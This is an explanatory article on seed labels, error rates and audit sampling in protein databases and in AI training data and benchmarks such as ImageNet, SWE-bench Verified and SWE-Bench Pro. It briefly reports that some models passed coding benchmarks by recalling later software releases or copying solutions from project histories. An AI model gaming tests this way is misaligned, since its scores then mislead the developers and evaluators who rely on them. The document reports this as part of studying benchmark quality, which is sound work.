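The number of entries matters less than how closely the remaining proteins resemble a tested one. About a fifth of the bacterial enzymes that Goudey and colleagues examined are only distantly similar to any tested enzyme with the same label, matching at fewer than 35% of positions. The researchers suggest re-examining these labels and giving them less weight as sources for new ones. Low similarity doesn't show that a label is wrong, and the threshold may miss some suspicious cases. For example, an enzyme that matches a tested one with the same label at 40% of positions would pass, even if it matched a tested one with a different label at 70%.

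### When the seed is wrong

Levy and colleagues found a wrong seed while testing their method for assigning EC numbers to enzymes. The method assigned protein P94598 the number 1.4.1.4, with an estimated probability of 1, but the database listed it as 1.4.1.3. Both numbers refer to glutamate dehydrogenases, but enzymes in 1.4.1.3 can use either NAD or NADP as a helper molecule, while those in 1.4.1.4 use only NADP.

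The database had labelled P94598 correctly. The method misclassified it because it closely resembles another Swiss-Prot protein, P95544, which was labelled 1.4.1.4. The paper cited for that label showed that P95544 belongs in 1.4.1.3. When Levy and colleagues corrected that one label, their method classified P94598 correctly.

Levy and colleagues noticed the problem only because P94598 already had a label that conflicted with the prediction. An unlabelled relative of P95544 could have received the wrong number with the same apparent certainty. They found two other mislabelled proteins, and the database's experts confirmed and corrected both. Three errors among 28,088 enzymes isn't an estimate of the error rate, because the team investigated only cases where the pattern of similarities looked odd.

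A seed set can also cause errors when every label in it is correct. In the same study, one EC class contained 1,252 proteins that pump hydrogen ions, and another contained 16 that pump sodium ions. Their sequences were too similar for the method to distinguish. It classified all 16 sodium pumps as hydrogen pumps, again with a probability of 1, because most of their nearest neighbours were hydrogen pumps. The probability reflected how common each label was in the reference set, so filtering out low-confidence predictions would not have removed these errors.

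### UniProt's new scope

Since release 2026_02, UniProtKB has kept only proteins from reference proteomes, other biologically important proteins, and all Swiss-Prot entries. Removing the entries marked for removal in January would raise Swiss-Prot's share of UniProtKB from 0.28% to about 0.4%, even if curators reviewed no more proteins.

UniProt also changed how it chooses reference proteomes. The old method grouped similar proteomes from different species, so some species had no representative. The new method selects at least one reference proteome for each eligible species, according to UniProt (2025). *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* (Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes reduced the number of proteins by 43% but added 34% more species.

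The selection depends on a score, with up to 5,000 points for completeness and up to 5,000 for how well the proteome represents the species' proteins. A proteome that the software chose previously gets 1,000 extra points, so another must be clearly better to replace it. A proteome that curators chose gets 11,001 extra points, one more than any other proteome can score in total, so the software can never replace the curators' choice.

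The eligibility rules explain much of the apparent conflict between the wider species coverage and Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's finding that UniProtKB would lose most of its archaeal entries. Raposo and colleagues exclude species with only provisional names, as well as most genomes assembled from mixed environmental DNA. Many archaea are known only from such genomes, so some lineages that nobody has grown in a laboratory nearly disappear from UniProtKB, even though more formally named species have a representative.

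Some protein families almost disappear too. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder checked 49,674 entries in InterPro, a collection of protein families and domains, and found 1,351 that would lose more than 90% of their UniProtKB proteins, including one that would lose all 686. The sequences remain in UniParc, UniProt's archive, but no longer appear in ordinary UniProtKB searches.

UniProt has been testing whether language models can draft summaries from scientific papers, and whether those drafts help curators work faster. It also accepts contributions from researchers, which had led to updates for 3,504 proteins by 2024, each checked by a curator.

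If models draft the seeds, reviewers have to catch mistakes that sound right. Aleksander and colleagues describe a test in which language models wrote definitions for new GO terms. Some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The team has since deployed a more advanced AI system to help research and create terms. Software checks the system's changes, and the team is still evaluating it.

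### Human writing as an anchor

The SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which helps run UniProt, says the expert-curated part of the database serves as a reliable training set for language models used in protein design. Developers of general language models have no comparable collection of reviewed text, but many can instead use archives from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI-generated text began to spread quickly.

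If a web archive dates from 2021, people probably wrote most of its text, though some of it may be machine-generated spam or machine translation. The date doesn't show whether the text is true. Swiss-Prot curators check whether a claim about a protein has support, but usually nobody has reviewed a 2021 web page in this way. Training on the archive can protect later models from losing rare words or styles, but the archive also preserves people's mistakes.

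Keeping a fixed archive of the original data was enough for Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models, but not for Alemohammad and colleagues' face-generating models. The regression formula for accumulating data, which limits the error to 1.64 times that of the first model, gives a rough idea of how large an archive has to be. In this simple setting, error is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so starting with about 64% more real examples, and generating proportionally more, would bring the limit back down to the first model's original error. But a larger archive would only delay the damage from one-sided errors.

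Fresh human data can keep reducing the error, but a small share does so very slowly. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the share of human data in each new batch determines how much the whole pool has to grow before the squared error in the mean falls tenfold:

| Human share of each new batch | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | about 10 times |
| 25% | 100 times |
| 10% | 100,000 times |
| 6% | about 200 million times |

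These figures come from fitting a bell curve, so they aren't forecasts for language models. But they do show why mistakes about who wrote the data can have a large effect. If a developer thinks humans wrote 10% of each batch, but models wrote 40% of that portion, the true share is 6%, and the growth needed is about 2,000 times greater than the developer expects.

### How an archive goes out of date

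Biology's seed sets change as biologists learn more. For decades, the accepted account of how the enzyme lysozyme works included a short-lived pair of charged molecules. Experiments in 2001 showed that the enzyme forms a chemical bond with its target instead, and Holliday and colleagues note that many textbooks still had the old version years later. GO removed 4,173 terms between 2022 and 2025, nearly 10% of its vocabulary, and added 768. A developer who trained a model on the 2022 version would have used many terms that GO's curators later withdrew.

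An archive of old web pages has no curators to make such changes. Suppose a word's frequency rises after 2022 from 10 uses per million words to 20. A model trained on equal amounts of old and new human text would learn a frequency of 15, and adding more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct this. The developer can give the old text less weight, but this also weakens the protection it provides against model-generated errors.

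An archive of pre-2022 human text gives the least protection on new subjects. Suppose half of a training set comes from such an archive, and people wrote 60% of the newer half. The human share is 80% overall, but only 60% for an event that happened in 2025, because the archive predates it. The archive helps most with subjects that people had already covered thoroughly, while generated text is most likely to dominate newer ones. Filters based on old data have a similar problem, as OpenAI's CLIP had with pictures related to Covid-19 and Wordle.

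Developers can fill some of these gaps by paying experts to write new examples on neglected subjects, much as UniProt's curators have focused on proteins that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. But this work is expensive, and developers have to make sure the experts didn't use a model. Expert writing may also add little where a reliable automatic check exists. In Amin and colleagues' maths experiment, training on human-written solutions worked about as well as five rounds of training on the model's own correct answers.

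FineWeb-Edu applies one minimum score to every page, whether it is about algebra or local history. A developer could instead set a separate cutoff for each subject, as biological databases do for each family, using good and bad pages chosen by experts. This would cost more, and subjects without willing experts would still have no reliable cutoff.

A seed set can also be used to check a model's answers. Aleksander and colleagues describe rBio, a biology language model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative that is rewarded during reinforcement learning for answers that agree with records in the Gene Ontology (GO). This discourages the model from inventing functions for well-studied genes, but GO can't confirm a correct answer that no curator has recorded yet. Training could therefore favour answers about vertebrate genes over equally good ones about archaea, because GO covers vertebrates more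 fully.

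## Audit samples in biology and in AI data

A seed set gives curators good labels to copy, but it doesn't show how many of the copies are wrong. The direct way to find out is to draw an audit sample, check each record against independent evidence such as a laboratory test, and count the errors. Jones and colleagues estimated the Gene Ontology's error rate without such checks but had to rely on doubtful assumptions.

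### What a sample can show

Suppose an auditor checks 200 records picked at random and finds 20 errors, so the estimated error rate p is 10%. For a sample of n records, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin here is 4.2 points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. The size of the database barely affects the margin if the database is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

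This formula fails when the auditor finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 checks with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300,000 errors in a database of ten million records. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors.

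Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, asked how many of 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya an expert must check to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. The usual formula gives 1,481. A stricter bound, which holds for any pattern of errors, requires 4,154. Their own method also carries a guarantee but typically needed only 603 checks, because it uses the errors found so far to decide which records to check next.

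A simple random sample gives little information about small groups. Suppose 95% of a database consists of well-studied proteins with a 2% error rate, and the other 5% consists of obscure proteins with a 60% error rate. A random sample of 200 will include about ten obscure proteins, so the margin of error for that group is about 30 points. If the auditor instead uses stratified sampling and takes 100 proteins from each group, the margin for the obscure ones shrinks to about 10 points. Weighting the two results by the size of each group gives the overall error rate, with a slightly smaller margin than the simple random sample gives.

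Errors shared by a whole protein family cause a different problem. Suppose an auditor checks ten proteins from each of 20 families and finds no errors. If every family is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the 200 checks provide only as much information as 20 independent checks, and up to 14% of families could be wrong. Treating all 200 as independent would wrongly put that limit at 1.5%. One protein from each of 200 families would be a much better sample.

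Even an exact error rate can fail to show how much the errors affect a result. The Kenyan labels help determine conservation payments through a diversity score, which is roughly the number of equally common species. The score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. Lin and colleagues point out that labelling cattle as a lion adds a rare species and can inflate the score, whereas confusing two common, related species may hardly change it.

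### A laboratory audit of one enzyme class

Rembeza and Engqvist audited the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15, whose members transfer electrons from small acids such as lactate to oxygen. In 2017, the BRENDA database listed 1,058 distinct, complete sequences in this class. Only 17 had experimental support or manual curation. Fourteen of those came from eukaryotes, although more than 90% of the class came from bacteria.

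All the known enzymes share a region called the FMN-dependent dehydrogenase domain, but only about 22% of the sequences in the class had it. The rest had different domains and formed clusters that were, on average, less than 16% identical to the sequences with the expected domain.

The researchers chose 122 sequences that covered the diversity of the class and tried to produce the proteins in *E. coli*. Only 65 of the proteins dissolved well enough to test. Of the 24 with the expected domain, 14 oxidised a range of acids, as known members of the class do. The 41 without it did not fit this pattern. Six oxidised only one acid, L-2-hydroxyglutarate, and most of the others were inactive or had no consistent preference. Further tests showed that several were dehydrogenases, which mainly pass electrons to something other than oxygen.

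The researchers picked the proteins for diversity, so the failure rate among them is not an estimate for the whole class. The published estimate of at least 78% is the share of all sequences in the class that lack the expected domain. If the tested members of a cluster don't behave like the known enzymes, and the whole cluster lacks the expected domain, the untested members are probably mislabelled too.

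A negative test can also mean that *E. coli* folded the protein badly. The proteins with the expected domain roughly indicate how often this happens. Of the 14 that had all seven amino acids important for the reaction, 12 worked. A failure rate of one in seven could not plausibly explain the results for all 41 of the others. However, the 57 proteins that didn't dissolve remain untested.

The 78% could also be too low. Up to 56 sequences with the expected domain have features of related enzymes that belong in other classes. If all of those are misclassified too, the figure is about 83%.

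By 2019, the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, but the number with the expected domain had fallen by 11, so the share without it had risen to 87%. (The paper gives 601 as the starting size in this comparison, but 601 is the increase.) New sequences had joined the clusters that were already mislabelled.

Rembeza and Engqvist can only speculate about where the errors began, but old experiments are the likely source. The discoverers of L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase mistook it for an oxidase, which put it in EC 1.1.3.15. Researchers also once believed that a group of *E. coli* genes encoded a glycolate oxidase, and the class they assigned it to later merged with EC 1.1.3.15. In both cases the original annotation was probably wrong, so allowing copying only from experimentally tested proteins would not have prevented the error.

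Ayres and colleagues got similar figures from their model, HiFi-NN, which gave a different label to 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones. They did no laboratory tests. Results from different software agree less on what these proteins are than on what they are not. HAMAP's rules labelled 241 of them as L-lactate dehydrogenases, while HiFi-NN gave only five that label.

Rembeza and Engqvist then screened every class in BRENDA by computer, using 5.3 million representative sequences. They found that 17.8% were less than 25% identical to the nearest characterised enzyme in their class, and 18.1% lacked the domains of the characterised enzymes. These labels are suspect, but some may be correct, because unrelated proteins can evolve to catalyse the same reaction. In *Discovery of Two Novel Oxidases Using a High-Throughput Activity Screen*, Rembeza, Boverio and colleagues (2021) found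 that a mislabelled archaeal protein was a long-chain alcohol oxidase, although it doesn't resemble any known enzyme of that kind. If BRENDA had labelled it correctly, the screen would have flagged the correct label as suspect.

The screen would also miss most errors of the kind Schnoes and colleagues found in their 37 families, where the mislabelled proteins closely resembled the enzymes they were named after. The 18% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on BRENDA's error rate.

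*Discovery of Two Novel Oxidases* reports tests of proteins from 12 oxidase classes. Of the 56 proteins the team could purify, 46 showed no activity, even on the molecule their label predicted. This result prompted the audit of EC 1.1.3.15. Because the audited class came from a group of enzymes that already looked doubtful, its error rate shouldn't be applied to enzymes in general.

The databases had corrected little by the time Rembeza and Engqvist published. They studied four of the mislabelled proteins in detail and found that, for each one, other researchers had already described a relative with the same activity. Only one of those papers had proposed transferring the label, and UniProt had corrected the *E. coli* protein in that case. The databases did not list the other proteins from those papers as tested, so software could not copy the right label from them.

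### Checking facts against the papers they cite

*Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues, 2014) found far fewer errors in two hand-curated databases, EcoCyc and the *Candida* Genome Database, which covers a group of yeasts. Checkers from outside each database took up to five facts from each randomly chosen gene's page and looked for each one in the paper cited for it. They confirmed all but 10 of 633 facts, an error rate of 1.6%.

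The checkers also made mistakes. They first reported 21 errors, or 3.3%. Database curators reviewed these and, with the checkers' agreement, removed more than half. Some of the facts were in the cited paper. Others were correct but came from a different paper, and Keseler and colleagues counted these as faulty citations rather than false facts.

Facts about the same gene may share errors, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole genes. The plausible range for the error rate was 0.3% to 2.8% for EcoCyc and 0.4% to 3.6% for the *Candida* database.

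This audit measured how accurately curators had transcribed the papers, not whether the papers were right. If a curator had copied the early claim that L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase was an oxidase, the checkers would have found the claim in the cited paper and marked it correct. So the 1.6% error rate is compatible with much higher rates in laboratory audits. Also, most labels in BRENDA come from software and have no paper of their own to check them against.

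The audit did help fix errors, because EcoCyc's curators correct any error they learn of. Users reported only about one error every two months, so the five confirmed errors in EcoCyc were as many as users would report in roughly ten months.

### Using a model to choose what to check

CIViC is a public database of how genetic variants affect the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. Anyone can contribute, but a small group of expert editors has to review the entries. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale et al., 2025) tested whether a language model could direct those editors to the entries most likely to be wrong.

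Their system finds relevant passages in the paper an entry is based on, then uses a small, specially trained Llama model to check whether the passages support the entry. It runs this check three times and flags the entry if any answer is unexpected. It flagged 278 of 1,431 entries. The team also checked a random sample of 90 entries by hand. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

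| Entries in the sample | Checked | Errors | Error rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 | 28.6% | 12% to 55% |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 | 3.9% | 1% to 11% |
| All | 90 | 7 | 7.8% | 4% to 15% |

Reisle and colleagues conclude that editors could catch more than half of all errors by reviewing just the flagged entries, which make up less than a fifth of the total. But their sample contained only seven errors, four of them in flagged entries. If one of those four had been in an unflagged entry, the share caught would have been 43%. The flags probably help, but the sample is too small to show how much.

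An expert then reviewed all 278 flagged entries and could assess 245 of them. Of these, 91 (37%) needed revision, already had a revision pending or had already been rejected. The 37% figure includes problems that editors already knew about, so it isn't directly comparable with the sample's 28.6%. Many of the new problems were imprecise terms, such as "breast cancer" where the paper specified a subtype, or came from a 2023 change in CIViC's format. Only 16 entries had plain human errors, such as the wrong disease.

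The team sent the flagged entries to CIViC's curators, who made corrections. Reviewing flagged entries can't show how many errors the model missed, so that estimate had to come from the 76 unflagged entries in the random sample. At the error rate in those 76, about 45 errors would remain among the 1,153 entries that the model passed, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 125.

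### Test sets for AI models

A benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key, and developers use benchmarks to compare models, data filters and training methods. Errors in the key can therefore influence what later models learn. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has been a standard benchmark for over a decade. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed no object from any category.

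The auditors had to change category definitions partway through, and when GPT-4o disagreed with their labels on a set of difficult images, they accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. They have released the new labels, and several earlier teams had also published corrections, but most researchers still use the labels from 2012. Errors have also passed into test sets that other researchers built from ImageNet's images or categories.

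Many newer benchmarks are made harder by keeping only questions that current models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, showed that this concentrates errors in the answer key. A good model fails a mislabelled image because it recognises what the picture shows. Using the new ImageNet labels, Guo counted 11.1% of all the original labels as wrong, but 61% of those on images that all 66 tested classifiers had failed.

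Auditors who start from model failures also get a sample with a high concentration of errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-problem programming benchmark. In each problem, a model must fix a reported fault in real software, and automated tests grade the result. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the selected problems. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

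The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the share would be higher if any of the other 362 had such flaws. Even 16% is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Choosing problems that models failed can also miss flaws, because a model that remembers the answer can pass an unfair test. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it knew details of the software's later release.

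An audit is most likely to find overly lenient tests among a model's successes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three of the software projects review solutions that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Maintainers also judge code on more than whether it works, so not every rejection means that the tests were wrong.

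SWE-bench Verified itself came from an audit. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 of them. The benchmark's developers later fixed many technical faults, but after the 2026 audit OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

The replacement had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they can't show how many of the other 445 are broken. The CIViC study avoided this gap by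 sampling entries that its model had passed.

Another auditor, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reviewed every task and judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

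### Labels and examples used for training

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, most of which developers use for training. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every label and found that about 10.5% were wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The original release did not define its categories, so the auditors had to write definitions before counting errors. Different definitions would give different rates.

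The best published model agrees with the original labels 98.8% of the time. If the audit is right, a model that classified every document correctly would agree only about 89.5% of the time. Models therefore seem to have learned many of the errors, which is possible when similar documents have the same wrong label. About 35% of the test documents are affected by near-copies shared between the training and test sets, which may also help explain the high agreement.

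A sample of 100 documents from each category would have been enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 1.5 points and each category's rate to within about 9. But Larson and Leach could have corrected at most 1,600 labels that way. They reviewed every document instead, so they could release a corrected collection. After they fixed the labels and other defects, the 13 models they retrained were 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate.

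A small sample can show how to fix most of the errors in a dataset when they share one cause. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a training set of programming tasks in which models wrote the problems, solutions and tests. The developers checked 150 random tasks by hand and found wrong solutions in 12.7% of them, which implies a rate of roughly 8% to 19% for the whole set. The expected test results were also wrong in 12.7% of the tasks, and in 94% of those cases the test expected an empty output. The developers added a simple rule to reject such tests before building the final training set. Only about one of the 150 sampled tasks had a wrong test result from another cause, but confirming how well the rule worked would require a new sample, because the developers had based the rule on the old one.

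An audit's result also depends on how strict the auditors are. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports a check of 100 generated office tasks that had passed earlier filtering. In 86, the question fully matched the workflow it was supposed to test. The other 14 were on the right topic but had faults such as a missing cross-check or a changed deliverable, so a looser standard would have passed all 100.

If a model does the auditing, its instructions need checking too. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, used a second model to review all 1,533 items. The first instructions for that model described some of the correct answers wrongly and left out guidance on others, and fixing them removed more than 600 serious complaints. People then read the flagged items and confirmed a defect in half to three-quarters of them, depending on the group. These findings led to changes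 in the dataset.

A web filter may have discarded many good pages even if an audit sample of its discards contains none. Suppose a filter discards about 91% of pages, as FineWeb-Edu's does, and an auditor finds nothing worth keeping in a sample of 150 discarded pages. By the 3/n rule, up to 2% of the discarded pages could still be good. Because the filter discards about ten pages for every one it keeps, the lost pages could equal up to a fifth of the finished dataset. Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking about 3,000 discarded pages and finding no good ones.
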